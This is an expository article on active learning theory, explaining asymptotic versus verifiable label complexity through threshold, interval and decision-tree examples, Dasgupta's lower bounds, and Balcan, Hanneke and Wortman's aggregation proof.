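# Asymptotic and verifiable label complexity in active learning

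## What is active learning, and how are labels counted?

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the learning algorithm chooses which examples an expert labels. It suits problems where raw data are easy to collect but labelling them takes a lot of work. A program can collect millions of webpages overnight, but a person has to read each page to say what it is about. Labelling the roughly 15 million pictures of ImageNet, a collection for training image classifiers, took 48,940 annotators and more than two years (Zhu 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*).

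The ordinary method, passive learning, draws examples at random and has an expert label all of them. An active learner picks one example from a pool of unlabelled ones, gets its label, and uses that label to choose the next example. In a variant, examples arrive in a stream and the learner decides immediately whether to ask for each one's label. Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, notes that a method built for one of these settings often works in the other with slight changes.

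The theory of active learning is mostly about how many labels a learner saves by choosing which examples to have labeled. The answer depends on whether we count labels until the learner has an accurate classifier or until it can show that the classifier is accurate, which may take many more.

### The setting

Examples come at random from a fixed probability distribution P, which the learner need not know. A classifier is a rule that gives every possible example one of two labels, +1 or −1. One particular classifier, the target f, gives the correct labels. The error rate of any other classifier h is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh example:

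er(h) = P(x : h(x) ≠ f(x)).

An error rate of 0.001 means one mistake per thousand examples on average. The letter ε stands for the learner's target error rate.

The learner searches for the target within a concept class, a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all straight lines that cut a plane in two. In the realizable case, the target belongs to the class and the expert never makes a mistake. Realizability is a strict assumption, which the agnostic case drops, but it lets the learner permanently rule out any classifier that contradicts even one label.

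In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2011) gives the learner a budget of n labels, and the learner returns a classifier after using at most n. The learner's label complexity is a number Λ(ε, f, P) such that any budget of at least that size brings the expected error to ε or less. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman call this "sample complexity" and instead require the error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure. In both versions the count may depend on the target f and the distribution P, because the same learner can need a few labels for one target and thousands for another in the same class.

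Unlabelled examples are not counted, and Hanneke assumes an endless supply of them. This assumption can affect how many labels the learner needs. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta built an example in which a small share τ of the data comes from a second source, and the learner can use points from that source to work out where to look among the rest. The learner needs very few labels if the pool has about 1/τ unlabelled points or more, but does no better than passive learning if the pool is much smaller.

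### The passive baseline

The number of labels passive learning needs depends on how flexible the concept class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold classifier on a line labels every point from some z upward as +1 and every point below z as −1. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but given two points, such as 0.3 and 0.6, no threshold labels the lower one +1 and the higher one −1, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which label +1 inside a stretch of the line and −1 outside it, can produce all four labellings of two points. They cannot produce every labelling of three points, because any interval containing the outer two also contains the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

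Hanneke cites a passive algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that learns any class of VC dimension d to expected error ε with at most d/ε labels on random examples, whatever the target and distribution. If the learner must instead reach error ε with probability 1 − δ, the best possible guarantee is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels, according to *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026).

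According to the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Blumer and colleagues proved a guarantee in 1989 for the simplest method, which returns any classifier in the class that fits all the labels. Their guarantee had an extra logarithmic factor in 1/ε, which Hanneke removed in 2016 with a more elaborate learner. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, have since proved that a very simple procedure does as well. It splits the labelled examples into three equal blocks, fits a classifier to each block, and takes their majority vote.

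Passive learning usually needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels. Suppose two candidate targets differ only on a region of probability ε. The learner cannot tell them apart until a random example lands in that region. With ε = 0.001, a sample of 100 random examples misses the region about 90% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 still misses it more than a third of the time. Balcan and colleagues describe the 1/ε rate as often but not always tight, since every passive learner has some targets that force it. The exceptions are mostly lucky guesses, as when a learner returns "everything is −1" by default and needs no labels because that is the truth.

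### What "asymptotic" means

The constants in these theorems can be enormous. The one in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is ten million, so for thresholds and ε = 0.001 the theorem, read literally, gives no guarantee until the learner has more than ten billion labels. Nobody thinks the procedure needs that many. The theorem is meant to show how the number of labels grows as the error shrinks, and there is a separate notation for describing that growth.

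A label complexity is O(1/ε) if it is at most some constant times 1/ε once ε is small enough. It is Ω(1/ε) if it is at least some positive constant times 1/ε. It is o(1/ε), which is a stronger condition than O(1/ε), if its ratio to 1/ε goes to zero as ε does, so that it eventually falls below any fixed positive fraction of 1/ε.

Throughout the subject, "asymptotic" means that ε goes to zero while the target, the distribution and the permitted chance of failure stay fixed, as Balcan and colleagues spell out. An active learner with an asymptotic advantage may still need more labels than a passive learner at a given ε. Suppose that, for some target, an active learner needs 10,000 + log₂(1/ε) labels and a passive learner needs 1/ε. The active learner's count is o(1/ε), but at ε = 0.001 it needs about 10,010 labels, while the passive learner needs 1,000. They need about the same number around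 ε = 0.0001, and at ε = 0.000001 the active learner needs about 10,020 while the passive learner needs a million. For a different target, the 10,000 might be ten million, and the active learner's count would still be o(1/ε).

Balcan and colleagues use "exponential" in a technical sense, for any label complexity that grows only as a power of log(1/ε), because 1/ε is exponentially larger than log(1/ε).

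### A threshold on a line

Learning a threshold is the standard example of such a saving in labels. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the target is a threshold in that interval, and the desired error is 0.001.

From n random labels, a passive learner can infer only that the target lies between the highest point labelled −1 and the lowest point labelled +1. Each of these points is, on average, about 1/n away from the target, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels to reduce the error to 0.001.

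An active learner can draw 10,000 unlabeled points and sort them. Their hidden labels must be a run of −1s followed by a run of +1s. To find the switch, the learner requests the label of the middle point. If it is +1, every point above it is also +1; if it is −1, every point below it is also −1. The learner repeats this on the points still in doubt, which number about 5,000 after the first label and 2,500 after the second. Hanneke shows that this binary search over m points takes at most log₂(m) + 1 labels, or 14 for 10,000 points.

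The learner now has correct labels for the whole pool, 14 from the expert and 9,986 by deduction. It can train any passive learner on all 10,000 and get the same classifier as if the expert had labeled every point, with an error closer to 0.0001 than to the target of 0.001. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a larger example, in which passive learning needs a million labels and binary search needs about 20. Halving the error would double the number of labels needed for passive learning, while binary search would need only one more.

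After the search, the learner can also bound its error. The search ends at two neighbouring points with opposite labels, and the target threshold lies between them. Any threshold the learner picks in that gap can misclassify only examples that fall inside the gap, so the error is at most the gap's probability. With evenly spread examples, that probability is the distance between the two points. For a pool of 10,000, it averages about 0.0002 and exceeds 0.001 in roughly one run out of 2,000. A learner that does not know the distribution can estimate the probability by drawing more unlabelled points and counting the share that lands in the gap, which requires no labels. Either way, the learner obtains a certificate, which is an upper bound on the error that is computed only from what the learner has seen and holds with a stated probability. Certificates are unusually easy to obtain for thresholds.

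### Asking only where the surviving classifiers differ

Binary search needs the points to have an order, and most data have none. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed a strategy that makes sense for any concept class. Researchers call it CAL, after the three initials. In the form that later theory uses, it runs like this:

1. Begin with the version space V, the set of classifiers that agree with every label so far. Before the first label, V is the whole concept class.
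2. Take the next unlabelled example at random.
3. If all the classifiers in V give it the same label, record that label and do not ask.
4. If at least two of them differ on it, ask the expert, and delete from V every classifier that had it wrong.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return any classifier still in V.

The region of disagreement is the set of points to which step 4 applies. In the threshold problem, suppose the target is 0.37 and the stream begins 0.62, 0.81, 0.20, 0.50, 0.45. The learner has no labels at first, so it requests the label of 0.62 and receives +1. Every remaining threshold is now at or below 0.62 and labels 0.81 as +1, so the learner does not request that label. It requests the label of 0.20 and receives −1, which shrinks the region of disagreement to the points between 0.20 and 0.62. Both 0.50 and 0.45 fall inside the region when they arrive,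 so the learner requests their labels. Both are +1, and the region shrinks to the points between 0.20 and 0.45.

In the realizable case, every label CAL records is correct. The target agrees with all the expert's answers, so it always stays in V, and any label that everything in V agrees on must also be the target's label. This argument fails if the expert makes even one mistake, because a wrong label can permanently remove the target from V.

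Cohn and colleagues attribute the saving to the labels that random sampling wastes. A new example is informative only if it falls in the region of disagreement. This region shrinks as learning goes on, so a passive learner uses a growing share of its labels on points whose labels it could have worked out, while CAL skips those points. In the threshold problem, CAL requests a label for the m-th example only if it is the closest so far to the target on its own side, which has a probability of about 2/m. These probabilities add up to about 18 labels over 10,000 examples. Binary search needed 14, so CAL uses only about four more, even though it never looks for the most useful question.

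A simpler method, which requests labels wherever a single classifier is uncertain, can miss part of the target. Cohn and colleagues trained a neural network on a target made of two separate regions, with a first random sample that happened to contain no positive example from the second. The network was confidently wrong there, and after ten more rounds of queries it had still not requested a label from that region. This can happen because the region where one classifier is uncertain can be much smaller than the region where the classifiers that fit the data disagree.

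A learner can use the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with the labels so far, without listing its members, even when the class is infinite. Dasgupta describes how. For each new example, the learner tries to fit a classifier to the labels so far plus the guess "+1", then tries again with "−1". If both attempts succeed, classifiers in the version space disagree on the example, so the learner requests its label. If only one succeeds, the learner infers that label. Fitting the classifiers can still be hard for rich classes.

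CAL also provides a bound on its error. Any two surviving hypotheses can differ only inside the region of disagreement, and the target is one of the survivors, so the error of whatever CAL returns is at most the probability of that region. Balcan and colleagues use a tighter bound, the diameter of the version space, which is the largest probability with which any two surviving hypotheses disagree. For thresholds the two bounds are equal, and both shrink by a roughly constant factor every few labels. For other classes, the diameter can be tiny while the region of disagreement still covers almost everything. This happens when each surviving hypothesis differs from the target only on a small patch, but the patches together cover most of the space. CAL then continues to request labels for nearly every example it receives.

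## How can a learner be accurate without being able to show it?

A learner that returns "everything is −1" by default makes no errors if that is true, but it still needs many labels to rule out having missed a region of +1s. Balcan and colleagues based their 2008 paper on this difference between being accurate and being able to show it.

### The two definitions

Write hₙ for the classifier that the learner returns from a budget of n labels. A function S(ε, δ, f) is a label complexity, for a given class and distribution, if some active learner satisfies

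Pr[er(hₙ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for every target f in the class and every budget n of at least S(ε, δ, f). In words, a learner with that many labels probably has an accurate classifier, whether or not anyone can tell.

For the verifiable label complexity, the learner must also output a certificate, the number bₙ. The condition becomes

Pr[er(hₙ) ≤ bₙ ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

So bₙ must be a true upper bound on the error and no larger than ε. Both conditions are needed because a learner could always output 1, which is a true but useless bound, or 0, which is small enough but usually false. Any budget that meets the verifiable condition also meets the plain one, so the verifiable label complexity is at least as large as the plain label complexity.

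The definition should be read as requiring bₙ to be valid at every budget and for every target in the class. As written, the formula restricts bₙ only once n has reached S(ε, δ, f). The learner doesn't know f, so it can't tell when that happens, and it can't use a bound that may be false until then. The lower bounds that Balcan and colleagues give for verifiable learning also hold only if bₙ meets the stronger requirement.

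Most earlier papers used a different version, in which the learner receives ε and decides for itself how many labels to request before it stops. Hanneke calls such learners self-verifying. Balcan and colleagues treat the two versions as essentially equivalent, since a learner that stops when it can guarantee error ε must have a bound of ε at that moment. One can convert either kind of learner into the other:

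- To make a learner that outputs bounds stop by itself, run it with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stop the first time its bound is ε or less. The budgets add up to less than about four times the number of labels it needed.
- To make a self-verifying learner output bounds, run it for errors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until the budget runs out. Then output the last classifier it finished, along with the error it guaranteed for that one.

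Both conversions have to divide δ among the runs, which costs little.

A practitioner can't use the plain label complexity to decide how many labels to buy, because it depends on the unknown target. In Hanneke's view, it is for designing learners. If one learner has a smaller label complexity than another for every target and distribution, it is the better choice, even if nobody can measure how much better in a particular application. He compares it to consistency in statistics, which guarantees that a method will eventually get the right answer but not when it will do so.

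### Learning an interval

Intervals on the line from 0 to 1 are the simplest case where the two counts differ. Suppose the examples are spread evenly. The target interval may be empty, in which case every label is −1. Balcan and colleagues describe a simple learner for this class:

1. Request the labels of random points until one of them is +1.
2. Run a binary search between 0 and that point for the interval's left end, and another between that point and 1 for its right end.
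3. Return the smallest interval that contains every point labelled +1. If the budget ran out before any +1 appeared, this is the empty interval.

Say the target has width 0.1, and we want an error of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence. A random point misses the interval with probability 0.9, and 29 random points all miss it with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. So 29 labels are enough for step 1. Each binary search starts with a stretch of length at most 1 that contains one end of the interval, and 11 halvings shrink it to at most 1/2048, or about 0.0005. The returned interval can be wrong only inside these two stretches, which together are shorter than 0.001. The total is 29 + 22 = 51 labels.

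A passive learner that returns the smallest interval containing its positive examples misses about 1/n of the probability mass at each end after n labels, so it needs about 2,000 labels for an average error of 0.001.

For a target interval of width w, the active learner needs roughly (1/w) ln(1/δ) labels to find the interval and 2 log₂(2/ε) to find its ends. The first number does not depend on ε, but it depends heavily on w. With 95% confidence, it takes 299 random points to hit an interval of width 0.01 and 1,497 to hit one of width 0.002.

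Hanneke applies the same idea to speed up any passive learner, as binary search does for thresholds. His version uses half of its n labels on random points and returns "everything is −1" if none of them is positive. Otherwise, the two binary searches determine the labels of a pool of about 2^(n/4 − 1) points, and the passive learner trains on that pool. With 100 labels, the pool has almost 17 million points. If the target has width 0.1, the first 50 labels all miss it in only about one run in 200.

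Hanneke's definition uses expected error, so he has to make the chance of missing the interval shrink along with ε. His search for a positive point therefore takes (2/w) ln(1/ε) labels, or about 138 for w = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. The count now grows with 1/ε, but only logarithmically.

Once the learner has found a positive point, the binary searches also give it a certificate of accuracy, as they do for thresholds. So for the target of width 0.1, 51 labels are enough for the learner to be accurate and to show that it is.

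### Certifying that there is no interval

If the target is the empty interval, the learner never finds a positive point, so it returns the empty interval whatever its label budget. That answer is exactly right, so the learner's label complexity for this target is zero.

However, the labels do not show this. After 20 random points, all labeled −1, the learner returns the empty interval. If the target had been an interval of width 0.1, the learner would have seen the same 20 labels about one time in eight, and its error would have been 0.1. Without some prior reason to think that intervals are rarely that narrow, it cannot distinguish the two cases.

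To certify an error of at most 0.001, the learner has to rule out every interval wider than 0.001. It can do this by requesting labels at 999 evenly spaced points, which cut the line into 1,000 gaps of length 0.001. If all 999 labels are −1, any interval that fits them lies inside one gap, so predicting −1 everywhere is wrong on less than 0.001 of the examples.

No other choice of points does better. Fewer than 999 points leave fewer than 1,000 gaps, and the gaps add up to 1, so at least one is wider than 0.001. An interval that almost fills this gap gives −1 at every point the learner has asked about, just as the empty interval does, so the learner outputs the same classifier and the same bound in both cases. If the target is the interval in the gap, "everything is −1" has an error above 0.001 and the bound is false. Returning a small interval instead doesn't help, because its width adds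 to the error whenever the target lies in a different gap.

This proof assumes a learner that is never allowed to be wrong. Allowing it to fail 5% of the time hardly changes the count:

1. Divide the line into 999 cells, each slightly wider than 0.001, and take a learner that certifies the empty interval at least 95% of the time when it is the target.
2. Suppose there is a cell that this learner leaves unqueried in more than 10% of its runs. Then in more than 5% of its runs, it issues its certificate without having looked in that cell.
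3. If the target were an interval filling that cell, those runs would go exactly the same way, since the learner would see the same labels. The certificate would then be false more than 5% of the time, which the definition forbids.
4. So the learner has to look in each of the 999 cells at least 90% of the time, which takes at least 899 labels on average.

A learner that hedges requires cells twice as wide, so there are half as many, but their number is still proportional to 1/ε. Balcan and colleagues state that the learner has to request labels in at least a constant fraction of the cells, so it needs Ω(1/ε) labels. About 3,000 randomly drawn points, all labeled negative, would also certify the empty interval with 95% confidence, so choosing the points reduces the number of labels by a factor of about three, however small ε is.

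Hanneke points out that the learner's error here is exactly zero, but that the learner can never verify this. A narrow enough interval always fits between the points it has checked.

### One hard target or many

As Balcan and colleagues say, the empty interval is effectively the only hard target among intervals, and setting a default answer handles it. Richer classes have many such targets, so the missing certificate matters beyond this one degenerate case.

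If the class is unions of at most two intervals and the target is the single interval from 0.2 to 0.5, the learner quickly finds the target's two ends. But those labels don't rule out a second interval of width 0.002 somewhere outside the first, or a narrow gap labelled −1 that splits the first into two. To rule these out, the learner has to check the whole line at a spacing of about 0.001, so it again needs about 1,000 labels.

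The same target was easy to certify when the class contained only single intervals. The learner's classifier and its labels can be identical in the two problems, which differ only in what other targets are possible. In the two-interval class, every target that is a single interval is hard to certify. The easy targets are those that consist of two intervals. Once the learner has found a positive point in each and a negative point between them, the target cannot contain another interval, and four binary searches for the endpoints complete the certificate.

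Hanneke describes the difficulty as knowing the maximum number of intervals but not how many the target needs. A good learner for this class has to search for regions it hasn't found yet and refine the boundaries of the ones it has. It can use the boundaries to bound its error only if it knows it has no more regions to find.

Decision trees are a more extreme case. A decision tree cuts a cube into boxes by splitting on one coordinate at a time, and gives each box a label. If the class allows any finite number of splits, then for any target and any small box, a slightly larger tree differs from the target only on that box. The learner would have to check about 1/ε separate boxes to rule these trees out, so every target in the class is hard to certify. Yet Balcan and colleagues show that when the data are spread evenly over the cube, an active learner needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels to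 be accurate, with constants that depend on the target tree.

However, they mention that classes of VC dimension 1 largely avoid the problem. For any fixed distribution, the verifiable label complexity of such a class is o(1/ε), so the number of labels needed to certify accuracy also grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε shrinks. The problem already appears at VC dimension 2, which is the VC dimension of intervals.

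### Dasgupta's lower bounds

Before 2008, theorists mostly studied verifiable label complexity, and many of the results were discouraging. The main success was for flat boundaries through the centre of a sphere, with the data spread evenly over its surface, where the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε). In 2005, Dasgupta showed that this does not hold for some targets if the boundary need not pass through the centre, even in two dimensions.

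Dasgupta's example puts the data on a circle. A line through the centre cuts the circle in half, but other lines can cut off a tiny arc. The target labels everything +1, and it has about 1/ε rivals, each of which labels one small arc of probability ε as −1. The arcs do not overlap, so a label from one arc tests only one rival, and the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to tell them all apart. Dasgupta pictures this as a star with the all-positive classifier at its centre and a rival at the end of each spoke. More unlabelled data from the same circle does not help. The same construction works for very narrow intervals, and he wrote that active learning "doesn't help at all in choosing amongst them".

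Dasgupta stressed that the number of labels varies with the target, from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε within the same class, and he did not conclude that active learning is useless for these classes. For the circle, he described a learner much like the one for intervals. It draws a pool of about 1/ε points, queries random ones until it has seen both labels, and then runs two binary searches. If only one label ever turns up, Dasgupta's learner queries the entire pool, whereas the 2008 learner returns its default answer when its budget runs out.

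The learner goes on because of how he framed the problem. If two classifiers that fit the labels differ by more than ε, then whichever one the learner returns, some possible target gives it an error of more than ε/2. He concluded that the learner must shrink the version space until no two surviving classifiers differ by more than ε. A learner that has done this necessarily has a certificate, so the certificate was part of the goal from the beginning, although nobody had listed it as a separate requirement. According to Hanneke, all the general analyses of noise-free active learning in this period applied to self-verifying learners, so the negative results applied to all of them.

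Balcan and colleagues report that results like these had led some people, whom they don't name, to conclude that active learning does not help for most problems. They call this conclusion a misconception, and in the abstract of their 2010 journal version they warn that the 1/ε lower bounds "should be interpreted carefully".

The answer depends on whether ε or the target is chosen first. In Dasgupta's construction, ε comes first, and the hard targets are those with a region of about that size. If we instead fix one of these targets, say an interval of width 0.001, and let ε shrink, the learner needs about 3,000 random labels to find the interval. It then needs about 30 more to reach an error of 0.0001, or about 42 more to reach 0.000001. Passive learning would need on the order of a million labels to reach the smaller error. The hard targets at ε = 0.000001 are different intervals, a thousand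 times narrower. More generally, Balcan and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension and any fixed distribution, some active learner has a label complexity of o(1/ε) for every target in the class.

They concluded from this that active learning "essentially always helps", and helps significantly in all but a few contrived problems. A round-up of that year's Conference on Learning Theory on the blog hunch.net, *Interesting papers at COLT (and a bit of UAI & workshops)*, was more measured. It described the result as showing that active learning is always better asymptotically, "although the gap may be small", and took this as evidence that the only obstacle to universal active learning is not knowing how to do it properly. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) still calls the original paper a breakthrough for showing that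 active learning always has an asymptotically better label complexity. That is accurate for classes of finite VC dimension and nontrivial targets, as long as "label complexity" excludes the labels needed for a certificate.

### When the two counts coincide

Balcan and colleagues point out that the two counts differ only when the bounds are allowed to depend on the target and the distribution.

Suppose we want a single number of labels that suffices for every interval at ε = 0.001. It must be enough for the interval of width 0.002, which the simple learner needs about 1,500 labels just to find. Any other learner also needs on the order of 1/ε labels, because the interval could be in any of about 500 places. So in the worst case, being accurate takes about as many labels as being accurate and proving it.

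More generally, if a bound on the label complexity is the same for all targets and distributions, the learner can calculate it in advance. It can request that many labels and then use the bound to certify that its error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ. The learner cannot calculate a bound such as (1/w) ln(1/δ) + 2 log₂(2/ε) in advance, because w is the width of the interval it is looking for. It may have more than enough labels by this formula and be unable to tell.

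According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, researchers have either restricted the data distribution or, like Balcan and colleagues, given up on worst-case bounds and let the label complexity depend on the target. More recent work treats the approach of Balcan and colleagues as part of a wider theory. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) identifies "true" and "unverifiable" sample complexity as earlier names for what it calls a universal rate, an error bound that holds for every target and distribution but with constants that may depend on them. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* counts the paper by Balcan and colleagues among a few early studies of such rates, none of which worked out the best possible rate for every class.

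## Why is there always an active learner that beats a given passive one?

A default answer handles the one hard target among intervals, but it cannot be right for all the hard targets in a richer class. Balcan and colleagues still proved that for any class of finite VC dimension and any given passive learner, there is a single active learner that beats the passive one on every hard target in the class.

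### The theorem

Fix a concept class of finite VC dimension, a data distribution and any passive learner, and write Sₚ(ε, δ, f) for that learner's label complexity. According to Theorem 6 of the 2008 paper, some active learner has a label complexity Sₐ with

Sₐ(ε, δ, f) = o(Sₚ(ε/4, δ, f))

for every target f on which Sₚ grows without bound as ε shrinks. So on each of these targets, the active learner eventually needs less than any fixed fraction of the passive learner's labels.

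The condition on Sₚ excludes targets that the passive learner gets exactly right, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a fixed number of labels, because no learner can improve on a fixed number by an ever-growing factor. The constant 4 is a by-product of the proof, and a similar argument brings it arbitrarily close to 1. It matters little when Sₚ is proportional to 1/ε, since dividing ε by four only multiplies the number of labels by four.

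The active learner may be designed for a particular passive learner and distribution, but it must work without knowing the target. Hanneke later removed the need to know the distribution.

Balcan and colleagues apply the theorem to the passive algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which needs at most c(d/ε) log(1/δ) labels, where c is a constant below 200. With d and δ fixed, this bound is proportional to 1/ε, so the theorem gives an active learner with a label complexity of o(1/ε). This corollary covers every target in the class, because any number of labels that suffices counts as a label complexity, and this bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, whatever the target is.

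Passive learners cannot match this in general. *A Theory of Universal Learning* cites a 1998 result by Antos and Lugosi that, for every d, gives a class of VC dimension d on which no passive learner can always do better than order d/n. For every passive learner, there is a case where the expected error after n labels is at least cd/n for infinitely many n, where c can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

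### Splitting a class into easier ones

The proof divides the class into subclasses that are each easier to learn than the whole. Intervals need only two subclasses. One contains just the empty interval, which takes no labels to learn, and the other contains every interval of positive width, which the learner can find and certify as before. The only remaining difficulty is that the learner doesn't know which subclass contains the target.

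For unions of at most m intervals, Balcan and colleagues use m + 1 subclasses, one for each number of intervals from 0 to m. The single interval from 0.2 to 0.5 was hard to certify in the class of at most two intervals because a narrow second interval could be anywhere, but the subclass of exactly one interval has no second interval to rule out.

The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. Suppose the target has exactly j intervals, and its narrowest stretch of +1s or −1s has probability w. Any other classifier with exactly j intervals that differs from the target on less than w of the data must agree with it somewhere in every stretch. It therefore has one interval for each of the target's, and can differ from the target only near the ends of those intervals. The region of disagreement therefore shrinks as the version space does, so CAL needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels to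 learn the target and certify the result, with constants that depend on w and m.

Balcan and colleagues split other classes in similar ways. They group decision trees by number of leaves, and they separate flat boundaries that divide the data from those that leave it all on one side.

### Running all the subclass learners

Since the learner doesn't know which subclass is the right one, it tries several and compares the results. With a budget of t labels, the aggregation algorithm works like this:

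1. Run a separate active learner for each of the first N subclasses, giving the i-th one t/(4i²) labels. However many subclasses there are, these shares add up to less than half the budget.
2. For each pair of classifiers that come back, go through fresh unlabelled examples until L of them turn up on which the two differ, and request those labels. L is 72 ln(4N/δ), rounded up.
3. Give each classifier a score, which is the largest number of mistakes it made against any one rival. Return the classifier with the lowest score.

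N is the largest number for which N² × L is at most half the budget t. N grows with t, so the learner eventually tries every subclass.

In one example, the budget is 10,000 labels, δ is 0.05, the class is that of at most two intervals, and the target is the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. N is then 3, which happens to be the number of subclasses. The learners for zero, one and two intervals get 2,500, 625 and 277 labels, and each comparison uses 395 labels.

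The zero-interval learner returns a classifier that labels everything −1, which is wrong on 30% of the data. The one-interval learner needs only about 50 labels to bring its error below one in a million, so 625 are plenty. The two-interval learner has no guarantee, because the target isn't in its subclass. Suppose it finds the true interval but adds a false one from 0.700 to 0.702, where it happened to request no labels.

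The comparisons identify both bad classifiers. The first two classifiers differ almost only between 0.2 and 0.5, where the first, "everything is −1", is always wrong. The second and third differ almost only between 0.700 and 0.702, where the third is always wrong. So the second, the one-interval classifier, scores about 0, the other two score about 395, and the algorithm returns the right one. Finding 395 examples in such a narrow interval takes about 200,000 unlabelled examples, but only 395 labels.

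If two classifiers are almost identical, the search for points on which they differ could go on indefinitely. Hanneke, who uses a similar procedure in later work, suggests stopping the search after a set number of unlabelled examples. Classifiers that differ so rarely have nearly the same error, so it hardly matters which one the learner picks.

### Why comparing is cheap

With only two possible labels, exactly one of two classifiers is right on any point where they disagree. On points where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these points add the same amount to each classifier's error. The labels of the points where they disagree therefore determine which classifier is better.

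Suppose two classifiers have error rates of 0.001 and 0.01. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 0.011 of the data, and the better one is right on 0.010 of it, or about 91% of the points where they disagree. If some of their mistakes coincide, that percentage is even higher. Labeling five of these points at random and choosing the classifier that is right on most of them identifies the better one more than 99% of the time. Finding five such points by labeling random examples would take about 455 labels.

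Five labels are also enough if the errors are 0.00001 and 0.0001. The disputed points are a hundred times rarer, so the learner must search a hundred times as many unlabelled examples to find them. The better classifier is still right on at least 91% of the disputed points. The number of labels depends on the ratio of the two errors and not on how small they are.

The labels of the disputed points do not measure either classifier's error. If both classifiers also made the same mistakes on another 20% of the data, their errors would be 0.201 and 0.210, but the disputed points and their labels would be the same. A learner can therefore choose the better classifier with confidence and still be unable to certify its error.

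Comparing is expensive when the errors are nearly equal, since each classifier is then right on about half the disputed points. But the wrong choice does little harm in that case, so Balcan and colleagues ask only for a classifier with at most twice the error of the best one. The number 72 comes from this requirement:

- Against any rival, the best classifier is wrong on at most 1/2 of the disputed points.
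- If a rival's error is more than twice the best one's, the rival is wrong on more than 2/3 of the points on which the two differ.
- The algorithm has to tell these cases apart, so the proof uses the midpoint, 7/12, which is 1/12 away from each. By a standard inequality (Hoeffding's), the share of mistakes among L random points is off by more than 1/12 in a given direction with probability at most exp(−L/72). With L = 72 ln(4N/δ), that is δ/(4N), which is small enough to cover all N classifiers.

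Machine learning practitioners face the same choice when they have several trained models and few labels for their own data. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, tested a method called CODA on 26 such tasks in image and language classification. CODA treats the models' combined prediction as a provisional answer and uses it to estimate what kinds of mistakes each model makes. It then repeatedly requests the label estimated to reveal most about which model is best. In more than half of the tasks, it found a model within one percentage point of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels, and in more than 80% with fewer than 100. Earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands. Kay and colleagues could check CODA's choices only because their test data were already fully labelled, which a user's data would not be.

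The argument applies to accuracy but not to every way of rating a classifier. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) describes an experiment that revealed the label of every example on which at least two candidate models disagreed, about 21% of the data on average. These labels were enough to identify the most accurate model in all 108 test conditions, but never enough to identify the best model by AUGRC, which also takes into account the confidence scores a model uses to decide when not to answer. The labels of the other examples affect AUGRC too, because models can make the same prediction with different confidence.

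*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) deals with the same problem for the F1 score, which is twice the number of correctly flagged examples divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number that are actually positive. Suppose two classifiers flag the same 100 examples, one flags ten more, of which three are positive, and all the examples that neither flags are negative. The more cautious classifier has the higher F1 score if all 100 shared examples are positive (0.99 against 0.97), but the lower one if only ten are (0.18 against 0.21). The labels of the ten disputed examples are the same in both cases, and the cautious classifier is more accurate in both.

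### The price of not knowing the subclass

Theorem 8 of the 2008 paper gives the cost of the whole procedure. If the target f is in the i-th subclass, and that subclass's learner has label complexity Sᵢ, the number of labels that suffices is the larger of

4i² × Sᵢ(ε/2, δ/2, f) and 2i² × 72 ln(4i/δ),

with Sᵢ and the 72 ln(4i/δ) each rounded up. The first number makes the i-th learner's share of the budget large enough. It uses ε/2 because the final choice may double the error. The second makes the budget large enough for the algorithm to reach the i-th subclass at all, and it doesn't depend on ε.

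For the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, which is in the second subclass, the bound is 2,928 labels at δ = 0.05 for any ε that could matter in practice, because the second number is the larger one. Passive learning needs about 2,000 labels for an interval at ε = 0.001, so the bound doesn't show an improvement there. At ε = 0.000001, passive learning needs about two million labels, far more than the bound.

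The factor i² can be very large. If the classifiers in a class can be put in a list, like all thresholds at fractions, each one can be its own subclass, with nothing left to learn within it. The label complexity for each classifier is then a constant that doesn't depend on ε, but for the thousandth classifier on the list, the bound is about 1.6 billion labels.

### Extending the method to every class

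To prove Theorem 6, Balcan and colleagues show that every class of finite VC dimension has a suitable split. Their argument uses the boundary of a classifier, the set of points on which classifiers arbitrarily close to it still disagree. The boundary of a threshold at 0.37 is a single point, because thresholds within distance r of it disagree only between 0.37 − r and 0.37 + r. The boundary of the empty interval is the whole line, because a tiny interval can be anywhere.

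The easy case is a class in which every boundary has probability zero. The active learner uses a third of its budget to label random examples. The classifiers that fit those labels are all close to the target, so their region of disagreement is small. The learner then goes through fresh examples as CAL does, using another third of its budget to request labels inside the region and inferring the labels outside it. If the region holds 1% of the data, 1,000 requests yield about 100,000 correctly labelled examples.

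The passive learner then trains on these examples. As the budget grows, the region's probability goes to zero, so the number of labelled examples per request grows without limit. The active learner therefore improves on the passive one by more than a constant factor. In the proof, the passive learner trains on three separate blocks of these examples, in case one run goes badly, and the last third of the budget is used to compare the results.

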